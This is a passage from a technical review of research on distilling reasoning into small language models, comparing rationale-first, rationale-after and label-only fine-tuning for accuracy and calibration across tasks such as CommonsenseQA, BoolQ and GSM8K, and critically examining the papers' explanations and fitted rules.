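Wadhwa and colleagues then damaged the rationales in various ways to find out which part helps. The table gives the average over the nine student-dataset pairs.

| Training target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 64.9 |
| Rationale, then verdict | 69.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then verdict | 32.7 |
| Verdict, then rationale | 73.2 |
| Verdict, then shuffled rationale | 72.0 |
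| Verdict, then 15 key tokens | 74.2 |
| Verdict, then 15 words similar to the answer | 64.8 |

The researchers scrambled the words inside each rationale. Their example ends "because B is answer The". When the rationale came after the answer, scrambling it lowered all nine scores, but only by 1.2 points on average, out of a gain of more than eight. So most of the student model's benefit can't come from reading a coherent argument.

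Accuracy fell sharply when the scrambled text came before the answer, probably in part because the students often failed to give a usable answer at all. On QuaRel, a two-option task where guessing gets 50%, the three students scored 33%, 45% and 21%, and poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce scores that low. The shuffling result therefore shows that rationale-first students do badly after writing scrambled text, but not how much they rely on good logic.

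The next experiment replaced between 10% and 90% of the rationale tokens with a mask symbol. Masking up to about 20% made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. The rationale-first students did worse than label-only students with 60% masked, and often wrote mask symbols until they hit the length limit when masking was heavy. The rationale-after students kept some of their advantage over label-only students until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, then fell to the label-only score.

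That last drop is useful evidence. A heavily masked rationale is as long as the original, so if the benefit came just from giving the model a longer target, it would have survived. (*Regularization Through Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on classification, points the other way, because *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports gains even from random words.)

Writing a rationale first also gives the model more steps of computation before it answers. To test whether that explains the gains, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a fixed number of placeholder tokens before the answer. Accuracy rose until there were about eleven placeholders, then levelled off and eventually declined. It never beat the accuracy from training on real rationales, so extra computation can explain some of the gain from putting the rationale first, but not all. It can't explain the gain from putting the rationale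 after the answer, because those models do no extra computation before they answer.

In the last test, the researchers used integrated gradients to find the tokens that matter most in each rationale. This method scores each token by how much the model's answer changes as the token's representation goes from a neutral value to its real one. They kept the fifteen highest-scoring tokens in each rationale and put them after the answer. For a QuaRel question asking whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, this left roughly "B because bodybuilders more strength translate throw baseball faster". Students trained on these fragments did about as well as students trained on full sentences, and shuffling the fragments lowered their score by only 0.4 points.

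People were worse than the gradient method at picking the words to train on. The researchers paid crowdworkers to mark up to fifteen words in each of about 2,000 QuaRel rationales. Students trained on those words averaged 73.4% on QuaRel, compared with 69.8% for students trained on labels alone and 77.7% for those trained on the tokens the gradient method chose. The crowdworkers missed about four in ten of the method's tokens.

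Students trained on words that merely resemble the answer scored the same as those trained only on labels. The researchers chose these words by taking the answer word's fifteen nearest neighbours in Word2Vec, an older system that places words with similar usage close together. The useful tokens seem to be the ones that connect the question to the answer, as "strength" does in the pitching example and a synonym for "bodybuilder" wouldn't.

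### Confidence inside the model

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how early in GPT-2's 48 layers the correct answer becomes likely. They used TunedLens, a tool that estimates which token the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. For test questions that all three versions of GPT-2 got right, they checked at which layer the probability of the correct verdict passed 0.6 in 80% of cases. This happened by layer 32 for the rationale-after model, around layer 39 for the rationale-first model and around layer 44 for the label-only model.

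The researchers conclude that training on rationales makes a model confident in its final answer earlier. This is weak evidence about calibration because they left out every question that any of the models got wrong. We therefore can't tell whether a student also reaches 0.6 by layer 32 on wrong answers. They also did not measure ECE, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rationale-after student's final probabilities are more trustworthy than a label-only student's.

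### What the gain could come from

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the rationale gives the student more information during training. The label identifies B as the answer, and the rationale adds that strength is relevant to it. The student absorbs this information into its weights, so it needs to write only the answer at test time. The researchers acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism, and describe their work as ruling out some explanations.

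That reading is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of whether reasoning first helps. The teacher's rationales open with "The answer is B because", since the teacher had the answer and the worked examples in its prompt all opened that way. A rationale-first student therefore gives its answer at about the fourth token and uses the other thirty or so to justify it, so neither version of the student reasons before answering.

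Lee and colleagues blamed this habit of stating a known answer early for the damage in their maths experiments, described earlier. The strength of the habit in a teacher predicted the size of the damage across eight models, and a developer can measure it on a small sample of the teacher's output before training. Lee and colleagues found no such damage on multiple-choice tests, so the habit may not have lowered Wadhwa and colleagues' scores. But a rationale that worked towards the answer might have done better when placed before it.

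The students were also small, all under 3 billion parameters, and the questions came without passages. The missing passages seem like the bigger problem for applying the result to BoolQ. A commonsense question doesn't mention that bodybuilders are strong, so a rationale that includes this fact may give the student information it lacked. In reading comprehension, the facts are already in the passage, so a rationale has less to add beyond identifying the right sentence.

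### Post-Semantic-Thinking

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had already reached a similar result from a different concern in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*. (An earlier version was titled *Post-Semantic-Thinking*, the name other papers tend to use.) They worried that small models constantly make small mistakes in their rationales, and that a verdict that depends on the rationale picks up those mistakes, so they put the verdict first.

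One study trained GPT-2 Large and T5-Large, each with under a billion parameters, on GPT-3.5's rationales for twelve tasks. Rationale-after training did best in most comparisons, and rationale-first training did best in a few, mainly in arithmetic. On StrategyQA, a yes/no task, GPT-2 Large scored 63.3% with label-only training, 63.6% with rationale-first and 63.9% with rationale-after. T5-Large scored 63.5%, 58.2% and 64.9%, respectively. With rationales from a different teacher, T5-Large's rationale-after score was 63.5%, the same as with labels alone. On these yes/no questions, putting the rationale after the answer mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that rationales can cause, and added a point or so at best.

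Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of rationale-after training as an "error amplifier". They argue that when a student model picks the wrong answer, it then writes a strange justification that differs a lot from the teacher's text. This raises the loss, so training concentrates on questions that are hard for the student. In support, they show that the gap in loss between correctly and incorrectly answered questions widens during rationale-after training.

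The argument doesn't match the stated loss. In training, the student predicts each rationale token after seeing the *correct* verdict, whatever it would have answered itself, so it never has to justify a wrong answer. A weaker version of the argument could still hold if a student that would have answered wrongly also predicts the correct justification less well, and so learns more from it.

The order can also be chosen for each question. An added module estimates whether a question is complex and steers the student to reason first or answer first. It chose reasoning first for a question about whether a hundred thousand lolcats could fit on a first-generation iPhone, and answering first for one about whether guitarists need both hands to play. With this module, GPT-2 Large scored 65.1% on StrategyQA and T5-Large scored 65.4%, about a point and half a point better, respectively, than when they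 always answered first. Always answering first was at least fifty times faster than always reasoning first, which may matter more in practice than the gain in accuracy.

### Five papers on one dataset

CommonsenseQA appears in all five of these papers, and the scores for rationale-first training disagree wildly.

| Paper | Student | Label-only | Rationale-first | Rationale-after or separate task |
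|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* | GPT-3, 6.7B | 76.2 | 56.8 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | 63.0 | 67.0 | not tested |
| Hsieh and colleagues | T5, 220M | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 52.7 | 35.0 | 56.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | T5-Large | 69.5 | 49.6 | 70.6 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 |

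Compared with labels alone, writing a rationale first led to results ranging from a 20-point loss to a 4-point gain. Answering without writing one first gained 1 to 4 points in these rows. The gains are modest, but writing the rationale first carries a much greater risk of a large loss.

Differences between the rationales probably explain much of the spread in results. Wadhwa and colleagues used short rationales that named the answer immediately, which gave a small student model few chances to make a mistake. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 300 tokens, and their students drifted off topic, in one case writing most of the rationale about the wrong airport.

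### Larger students

GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and larger students write better rationales, so the effect of order might be smaller or even reversed for them. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*) tested two 7-billion-parameter models that read images as well as text, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They trained each model on both orders at once, using the same rationales, and then asked for one order or the other at test time.

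Their largest dataset, e-SNLI-VE, replaces the premise of an inference task with a photograph, so it resembles reading comprehension with a picture as the passage. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, both models had F1 scores 1 to 5 points higher on all three verdicts when they answered first than when they reasoned first.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 score of 79.2 on contradictions when it reasoned first, against 52.1 when it didn't. After fine-tuning, it scored one point lower when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have made up for something about the task that the model later learned in training.

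Elsewhere the order made little consistent difference. On the easy questions in A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images that require outside knowledge, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL scored 1.5 points higher when it answered first, and LLaVA-1.5 scored the same either way. On the hard questions, the two models did better with opposite orders, but there were only 70 of these questions, so each is worth 1.4 points. Liang and colleagues did not include a label-only version, so their results don't show whether training on rationales helped.

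*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared prompts that asked models for evidence from a text document before or after their verdict, without any training. GPT-4 was mostly more accurate when it gave its verdict first, and the order made a significant difference on three datasets, including MultiRC. Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. On two datasets, asking for evidence helped more than the order did, raising GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points, and the paper suggests that longer documents benefit more. On the other three, the effect of asking for evidence was marginal and sometimes negative.

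The best evidence on training student models with passages is still the Chinese experiment by Shi and colleagues, which used models of up to 32 billion parameters. Models trained to write the rationale after the answer scored lower on both reading tasks than models trained only on labels. Wadhwa and colleagues found the opposite on commonsense questions. This difference would be expected if a rationale helps mainly by supplying facts missing from the input.

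## A comparison across eighteen tasks

Most of the experiments described so far cover a handful of tasks each, and they differ in student, teacher, rationale length and much else. When rationale-first training gains four points in one paper and loses twenty in another, any of those differences could be the cause. Zhu and colleagues kept the set-up fixed and fine-tuned the same model on eighteen tasks, once with a rationale before the answer and once on labels alone, and measured both accuracy and calibration. The paper appeared in May 2025, but its main student and teacher models date from 2023.

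### The set-up

The student was LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, and the teacher was GPT-3.5. Each task got 20,000 training examples with rationales that had passed the usual answer filter. When a dataset ran out of questions before reaching 20,000, the researchers went through it again, so questions in small datasets had several different rationales.

The check on rationale quality was lenient. GPT-4o read 20 rationales from each task, 360 in all, alongside the correct answers, and judged whether each was helpful. It rejected one, and a human overruled it. In that case, a reviewer had found one program so easy that they had no use for a second one bundled with it, and the rationale called this a negative experience. GPT-4o objected that the reviewer might not have needed the second program. That objection seems fair, and one bad rationale in 360 is probably an undercount.

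Confidence is the winning answer's share of ten sampled votes. This measure is biased upward on two-way questions. If each sample is a coin flip, the winning side still gets about 62% of the votes on average, so the model looks overconfident by about 12 points.

| Type of task | Datasets | Effect of rationales on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | GSM8K, MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP | Rose by more than 40 points on each |
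| Science exam questions | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | Rose on both |
| Common sense | CREAK, CommonsenseQA | Probably rose on CREAK, fell on CommonsenseQA |
| Sentiment and topic | CR, SST-2, TREC, AGNews | Fell |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | PAWS, QQP | Fell |
| Natural language inference | ANLI, CommitmentBank | Probably fell on both |
| Does a word have the same sense twice? | WiC | Fell |
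| Who does the blank refer to? | Winogrande | Fell |

None of the eighteen tasks is passage-based reading comprehension. ANLI comes closest, because its premises can contain several facts. One premise covers a software company's founders, headquarters and product, and the model has to decide whether a further statement follows. CommitmentBank is the same kind of task. CREAK requires a true/false verdict, like a yes/no reading task, but has no passage.

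### Where accuracy fell

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, but the gains were much larger than the losses. Accuracy rose 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and fell 9.2 points on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. On CR, a set of product reviews to classify as positive or negative, the difference was 0.2 points.

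The direction of the effect has to be inferred for CREAK, ANLI and CommitmentBank, the three tasks nearest to reading comprehension. A later experiment used two mixtures of training data, one from tasks where rationales had helped and one from tasks where they had hurt. CREAK is in the same mixture as GSM8K and ARC. The paper describes that mixture as the harmful one, but GSM8K gained 51 points, so the two descriptions are almost certainly swapped and CREAK gained. The four arithmetic tasks, the two ARC sets and CREAK then make seven gains. With eleven losses, that accounts for all eighteen tasks, so ANLI and CommitmentBank must both have lost accuracy.

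In Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, a small model that wrote a rationale before the label scored the same on ANLI as one trained on labels alone, so the loss in accuracy there could be small.

### Calibration

Rationale-first training gave a lower ECE than label-only training on 12 of the 18 tasks. Since accuracy rose on only seven, at least five tasks had better calibration and worse accuracy. The table shows ECE for the five tasks where it improved most. The "untrained" model is LLaMA-2-7B before fine-tuning, with some solved examples in its prompt.

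| Task | Untrained, answer only | Untrained, rationale first | Label-only training | Rationale-first training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.581 | 0.037 |
| MultiArith | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.057 |
| ASDiv | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.501 | 0.063 |
| SVAMP | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.525 | 0.041 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.313 | 0.096 |
| Average | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.506 | 0.059 |

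Label-only training made calibration much worse here, raising the average ECE from 0.122 to 0.506, which means that the model gave wrong answers very consistently. With rationales, the average after training was 0.059.

Rationale-first training lowered the average calibration error from 0.105 to 0.059 compared with the untrained model that also wrote rationales, but most of that drop came from MultiArith. On the other four tasks, the average fell only from 0.069 to 0.059. Rationale-first training therefore mostly preserved the calibration that the model already had, while label-only training made it much worse.

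Four of these five tasks are arithmetic, and the fifth is a multiple-choice science exam. A label-only model has to answer a word problem without writing out the steps, which a 7-billion-parameter model can rarely do, so it learns to guess with high confidence. This kind of failure is much less likely in yes/no reading comprehension.

### The fit between accuracy and calibration

Across the eighteen tasks, the gain in calibration tracks the gain in accuracy closely. Zhu and colleagues fitted a straight line:

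ECE gain = 0.748 × accuracy gain + 0.046

The accuracy gain and the ECE gain both compare rationale-first training with label-only training, and a positive ECE gain means that ECE fell. The correlation between the two gains is 0.968. The fitted line crosses zero ECE gain at an accuracy gain of −0.061, so it predicts better calibration even when rationales lower accuracy by up to about six points.

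Three tasks have exact figures to compare with the line. On QQP, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, and ECE worsened by 3.2 points where the line predicts 2.3. On GSM8K, ECE improved by 54.4 points, compared with a predicted 42.6. On CR, it improved by only 0.3 points, compared with a predicted 4.4. The CR result is the most worrying because accuracy barely changed on this two-way task, as seems likely for an easy reading task.

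Part of the link is also plain arithmetic. Suppose a model is overconfident in every confidence bin. Its ECE is then its average confidence minus its accuracy. Write a₁ and c₁ for the accuracy and average confidence of the label-only model, and a₂ and c₂ for those of the rationale-first model. The improvement in ECE is

(c₁ − a₁) − (c₂ − a₂) = (a₂ − a₁) + (c₁ − c₂)

The first bracket on the right is the accuracy gain. If both models are always about equally confident, each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by a point, regardless of how rationales affect the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. On GSM8K, 0.509 of the 0.544 improvement in ECE (about 94%) comes from higher accuracy, and the other 0.035 comes from lower confidence.

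Label-only models are often this confident. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on labels for six tasks. The model got 33.7% of the questions wrong on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 31.0 points, and 32.6% wrong on the smallest version of Winogrande, with an ECE of 31.2 points. A model this confident can hardly become more accurate without also lowering its ECE.

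The more informative part of the fit is its constant term, 0.046. The fit predicts that rationales lower ECE by 4.6 points on a task where accuracy doesn't change, and that reduction would have to come from confidence that better matches accuracy. The CR result makes the estimate doubtful for easy two-way tasks. Still, at least five tasks improved in ECE while losing accuracy, so higher accuracy can't explain those improvements.

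### A rule for predicting the gain

Rationales helped most on the tasks that look hardest, so Zhu and colleagues tested three measures of difficulty to see whether any predicted the gain.

One candidate predictor of the accuracy gain was the average length of GPT-3.5's rationales, on the theory that harder questions need longer ones. Its correlation with the gain was only 0.001. The paper supports length as a measure of difficulty by reporting a correlation of 0.895 with an established measure across seven datasets. But almost all of that correlation comes from two datasets with extreme values, SST-2 and GSM8K. The other five are nearly identical on the established measure.

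The length of LLaMA-2's own rationales worked better, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers showed the untrained model solved examples from three other tasks, so that it would write a rationale without copying the style of the task at hand.

The best predictor was the simplest, the accuracy of the label-only model. Its correlation with the accuracy gain was 0.93 in size. The paper prints the rule as

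accuracy gain = 0.8031 × label-only accuracy + 0.6730

This can't be right. For a task on which the label-only model scores 90%, it predicts a gain of 140 points. The caption of the accompanying plot notes that the accuracy axis runs backwards, from high to low, and the minus sign evidently got lost in the flip. The corrected rule is

accuracy gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

Rationales should add about 27 points if the label-only model scores 50% and subtract about 9 if it scores 95%. The predicted effect is zero when the label-only model scores 0.673 / 0.803, or about 84%.

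The researchers checked the rule on two extra datasets and report that both fit it. In one, the task is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is subjective, and in the other, it is to work out whether a coin shows heads after a series of flips.

It helps to turn the rule around. Adding the label-only accuracy to both sides gives

rationale-first accuracy = 0.673 + 0.197 × label-only accuracy

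Under this rule, a task on which label-only training scores 20% should get 71% with rationales, and one on which it scores 95% should get 86%. A rationale-first LLaMA-2-7B would therefore score between 67% and 87% on almost any task. The rule may describe these eighteen tasks fairly well, but it would be odd if it held in general.

The 0.93 correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because label-only accuracy is on both sides of the original equation. Even if the two accuracies were unrelated, subtracting one from the other would give a gain that has a strong negative correlation with label-only accuracy. The four arithmetic tasks have a lot of influence on the slope. On this line, a gain of more than 40 points corresponds to a label-only accuracy below 34%, far below that of most classification tasks.

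### Applying the rule to BoolQ

What would the rule say about yes/no reading comprehension? BoolQ isn't one of the eighteen tasks, but it is one of the six that Yang and colleagues used, with the same LLaMA-2-7B. They trained a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model alone, a cheap method called LoRA, and shortened the passages to save computation. Trained on labels, the model scored 86.1%. The rule gives

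0.673 − 0.803 × 0.861 = −0.018

so rationales should cost about 1.8 points, leaving about 84.3%. In a second run, where they set aside a fifth of the training data, the label-only score was 85.8% and the predicted loss is 1.6 points.

This is a fairly bold extrapolation, because the rule comes from tasks without passages and the BoolQ score comes from another group that used a different training method. The predicted loss is also so small that a slightly different line would turn it into a small gain.

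Other researchers have measured the effects of training models to write rationales for passages, so we can check the rule against their results. The table shows the change, in points, from label-only to rationale-first training for Xu and colleagues' two BoolQ models and for Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on their five Chinese task groups.

| Model and task | Label-only score | Predicted change | Actual change |
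|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 90.7 | −5.5 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, BoolQ | 89.4 | −4.5 | −7.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, reading comprehension | 87.5 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, stance | 94.4 | −8.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, topic | 94.5 | −8.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, Chinese linguistics | 76.7 | +5.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, reading with common sense | 89.5 | −4.5 | −21.1 |

The stance row is closer to yes/no reading comprehension than its name suggests. In one of its three datasets, the task is to decide whether an answer to a question means yes or no. In another, the task is to choose among several opinions, given a text and a question. The reading comprehension row covers copying the answer out of the passage.

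The rule predicts the correct direction wherever the label-only model does well, including every row that involves reading. This is only a modest success, because rationale-first training did worse than label-only training in every row of the table. The predicted effect size is close only for Qwen1.5 on reading comprehension. In the other rows where the direction is correct, the predicted size is off by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7.

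Shi and colleagues tested four model sizes on five task groups. In nine of the twenty comparisons, the label-only model scored below 84, where the rule predicts a gain from rationale-first training. Rationale-first training instead scored lower in all nine, by 6.5 to 16.9 points. The largest losses often came on the tasks with the longest rationales, the opposite of what the length version of the rule predicts.

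Differences in method could explain some of this. Zhu and colleagues took a vote over ten of the model's answers, which helps when a model makes careless mistakes, while Shi and colleagues scored a single answer. The language, the teacher and the metric also differ. But a simpler explanation is that tasks are difficult for different reasons. A word problem is hard because it needs intermediate results, which the model can write down in a rationale. A logic puzzle or a grammar question may be hard because the text is easy to misread, and writing more about it gives the model more chances to misread it.

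On a yes/no reading task, a low score from a model trained only on answer labels is a weak reason to add rationales. It matters more whether the questions take several steps to answer, which a developer can check by reading twenty of them.

### Blank rationales

Losing accuracy by adding information is strange, because a model could in principle write the rationale and ignore it. To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with meaningless numbered placeholder tokens, followed by the answer. They tested three tasks on which rationales had lowered accuracy, using 55 placeholders for WiC, 38 for QQP and 32 for Winogrande to match the average rationale length.

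Accuracy returned to the label-only level, so neither the extra tokens before the answer nor the extra computation that comes with them lowers accuracy. The researchers conclude that the content of the rationales causes the drop. The extra computation also didn't help on these tasks, whereas placeholders had helped Wadhwa and colleagues' much smaller GPT-2 on common-sense questions.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the test can't distinguish between two explanations. A bad rationale could mislead the model at test time, which is the explanation the paper favours. Or learning to write rationales could crowd out learning verdicts during training, as the loss calculation in the first section suggests. Blank rationales remove both problems. They have no content to mislead the model, and because the placeholders are the same for every question, the model memorises them almost immediately and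 has only the verdict left to learn.

In another small experiment, the researchers cut a single rationale off at various points, had the model give 100 answers from each point, and counted how many were right. The probability of a correct answer rose and fell and then jumped at one place, whereas they had expected it to climb gradually. This fits the idea that one or two words in a rationale determine the answer and the rest is filler, though it is only one example.

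### A hundred errors

The researchers also collected 100 questions that the rationale-first model got wrong and the label-only model got right, and sorted the errors by type.

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| The rationale is illogical | 57% |
| The rationale makes sense but misses the point | 18% |
| The rationale only restates the question | 23% |
| The verdict contradicts the rationale | 2% |

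Illogical rationales are the largest group. In one Winogrande item, Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because someone wakes up late, and the model has to identify who. The model gave a rationale that was worded as a reason but contained no reasoning. It wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and answered Hunter.

An example of an off-topic rationale comes from a news item about the computer maker Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference. The model wrote that this was a company making decisions about its conferences and chose "Business", but the correct label is "Science/Technology". In the restating group, the model had to classify the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" by topic. It wrote that the question was about the position Willie Davis played in baseball, so it was about an "Entity". The dataset's label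 is "Human Beings".

Many sensible people would make those last two mistakes. Both datasets have their own conventions for separating categories, and a model learns them quite well from 20,000 labels. Reasoning from the meaning of the words doesn't help the model follow these conventions and may lead it away from them. This could partly explain why rationales hurt on classification tasks. It matters less for BoolQ, where "yes" and "no" mean roughly what they usually mean, although annotators have habits there too.

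The model reasoned correctly and then wrote the wrong verdict in only 2 of the 100 errors, so when a rationale-first model is wrong, the problem is almost always in the rationale. In 23 of the errors, however, the rationale only restated the question, and the model in effect guessed the answer, as a label-only model would have to.

The sample contains only questions on which rationales did harm, so it can't show how often they corrected a wrong answer. Its errors also come from tasks without passages. When Shi and colleagues did the same exercise on reading tasks, most errors were misreadings of the text followed by sound logic.

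### How well the result holds up

The researchers repeated six of the tasks with three other student models, Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-2-13B, and found that rationales still harmed performance on some tasks for every model. Accuracy and calibration gains were again correlated, with coefficients above 0.98, although each correlation is based on only six points. The slopes and intercepts differed between models, so the 84% break-even point probably does too.

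The conclusions were the same when the rationales came from better teacher models, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, instead of GPT-3.5. They also held with prompts written by two other people, and when one model was trained on several tasks together. Even GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning did worse on some of the tasks when it reasoned first.

Only one check, a search over training settings, changed the results much. The researchers tried learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.0005 and two to six passes through the data on three tasks.

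| Task | Accuracy change, default settings | Accuracy change, best settings | ECE gain, default settings | ECE gain, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | −9.2 | −4.7 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| CR | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K | +50.9 | +50.9 | +54.4 | +39.4 |

(All figures are in points, and a negative ECE gain means worse calibration.) The signs stayed the same, as the paper emphasises, but the loss on QQP halved and the calibration damage there nearly disappeared. The main experiments used the default settings for all eighteen tasks, so some of the eleven losses are probably overstated, and so is the difficulty rule based on them. Anyone comparing the two formats on their own data should tune both.

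### Why calibration might improve

The paper's explanation starts from a known problem with fine-tuning. Once a model answers a training question correctly, it can still lower its loss by giving that answer a higher probability, so its confidence keeps rising long after its accuracy has stopped improving. If the target is a single letter or number, the model has nothing left to learn except higher confidence. A long text gives the model many other words to predict, which weakens the pressure to raise its confidence in the answer. Training on several different rationales for the same question should weaken that pressure further.

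The researchers acknowledge that this is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with how they measured confidence. It concerns the probability of the verdict token, but their confidence is the share of ten votes. With rationales, those votes differ mainly because the model writes ten different rationales, so they can split even when each verdict is nearly certain. The improvement may therefore come more from sampling many rationales than from any effect of training on the verdict. If so, a developer who samples one rationale and uses the verdict's probability as the confidence wouldn't get the improvement.

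There is less overconfidence to correct on BoolQ. In the first of Yang and colleagues' two runs, the label-only model was wrong on 13.9% of the questions but had an ECE of only 4.0 points; in the second, its ECE was 7.4 points. Together, the two fitted lines imply that a rationale-first model should lose 1.8 points of accuracy on BoolQ and gain about 3.2 points of ECE. This estimate builds one extrapolation on another and mixes two ways of measuring confidence, but it suggests that the effects are small.

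### What the votes cost

Rationales add little to training time but much more to answering time. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes with rationales instead of 25. Zhu and colleagues report that the label-only model took about 0.12 seconds per question and the rationale-first model about 40 seconds. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the times were 3.5 and 60 seconds. The figures are rough, since a model twice the size shouldn't take 29 times as long to write a label. At the 7-billion-parameter speeds, the 3,270 questions in BoolQ's development set would take about six and a half minutes with labels only and about a day and a half with rationales.

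Temperature scaling improves a label-only model's confidence estimates with much less computation than rationale-first training. It divides the model's raw scores by one fixed number before turning them into probabilities. The developer picks the number that works best on a few held-out questions. This doesn't change which answer scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. When Yang and colleagues applied it to their label-only models, ECE fell from 7.4 to 2.5 points on BoolQ and from 26.1 to 4.6 on ARC-Challenge. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, rationale-first training reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge from 31.3 to 9.6.

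## Training on random or wrong rationales

When Zhu and colleagues replaced rationales with blank placeholders, accuracy returned to the label-only level. But a blank is an odd substitute because a model memorises it almost at once. Two later experiments used text that is harder to learn. One attached random words to the answer, and the other used coherent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Both kinds of text kept a surprisingly large share of the benefit of training on rationales.

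### Random words next to a score

*Regularization Through Reasoning*, the 2025 classification paper mentioned earlier, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations on a five-point scale for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. The conversations came from six datasets, including chatbot logs, film dialogue and questions about Amazon products. CoQA is the closest to reading comprehension, because its dialogues consist of questions and answers about a passage, but the model only rates the replies and never answers a question itself.

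The paper compares training on the score alone with training on the score plus an explanation, for three qualities on each of six datasets. It reports that training with explanations did better in all 18 comparisons, but one looks like a tie. For naturalness on CoQA, the mean squared error after one pass through the training data was 0.0211 either way, and the mean absolute error was slightly worse with explanations. For the other two qualities, explanations lowered the mean squared error on CoQA by 22% and 8%.

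The researchers also trained on 10,000 conversations from a mixture of all six datasets. On a set rated by experts, the squared error for naturalness was 0.0175 with scores alone and 0.0117 with explanations, a third lower. These errors are very small for a five-point scale, so the scores presumably run from 0 to 1. If so, the average rating was off by about a third of a point without explanations and about a quarter of a point with them.

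Explanations helped more on unfamiliar data. For naturalness, they cut the error by 15% on average when a model was tested on the dataset it was trained on, and by 22% when it was tested on a different one. This fits the experiments with planted cues and edited film reviews, where rationales helped mostly when the test items did not resemble the training items.

Cutting the explanations in the mixture from more than 150 words to the first 25 to 50 gave about the same error. The opening words usually state the overall judgement, so the rest may add little.

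The next experiment replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the naturalness error averaged over seven test sets (the six datasets and the expert-rated one). The last column shows how much of the real explanations' improvement each substitute achieved.

| Text that accompanies the score | Average squared error | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0179 | 0% |
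| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| The same, with common words drawn more often | 0.0160 | 35% |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
| The same, with common words drawn more often | 0.0159 | 37% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

Dictionary words gave a fifth of the improvement, and on three of the test sets, including CoQA, they did about as well as no words or slightly worse. Words taken from the explanations did better, even though they were unrelated to the particular conversation. The best came from explanations of conversations with the same score, so they probably carried some information about what that score means.

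Removing the rationales' meaning eliminated between half and four fifths of the improvement, depending on the substitute. The table therefore provides little support for the abstract's claim that the gains "arise less from meaning than from structure".

The interpretation of this result depends heavily on whether the explanation came before or after the score. The paper describes explanations as attached to a label and calls the method "label-plus-explanation" training, which suggests that the score came first. The results also suggest this, because random words helped here, whereas scrambled text *before* an answer severely hurt the performance of Wadhwa and colleagues' student models. The error depends only on the scores, so a fluent explanation does not lower it by itself. If the score did come first, the words can help only by changing the model's weights during training.

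### The regularisation explanation

The researchers attribute the gains from random words to regularisation, which means anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Suppose a training conversation has a naturalness score of 4. The model first learns general signs of a natural conversation. Label-only training can then lower the loss further by tying the 4 to a quirk of this conversation, such as an unusual name, but learning that rule makes the model's predictions on new conversations worse.

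If the target also includes 150 random words, most of each weight update goes towards predicting them. Because random words are unpredictable, the updates push the weights in a different direction for every example, which makes it harder for the model to retain the quirk. The paper compares this to adding noise to a vision model's training images, a standard technique that often improves accuracy on new images.

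This would also explain why heavily masked rationales had no effect on Wadhwa and colleagues' student models. A row of identical mask symbols is easy to predict, so after a few training steps it adds almost nothing to the loss and can't disrupt training. Random words keep adding to the loss because they stay unpredictable throughout training.

Memorisation may not explain the errors in the table, because they come from a single pass through the data, when the model has seen each conversation only once. Another possible explanation is the way the loss is calculated. If it is averaged over all the target tokens, 150 extra tokens reduce the weight of the score, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues found that better training settings alone could halve an apparent difference between two formats. A label-only run with a lower learning rate would distinguish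 between the two explanations.

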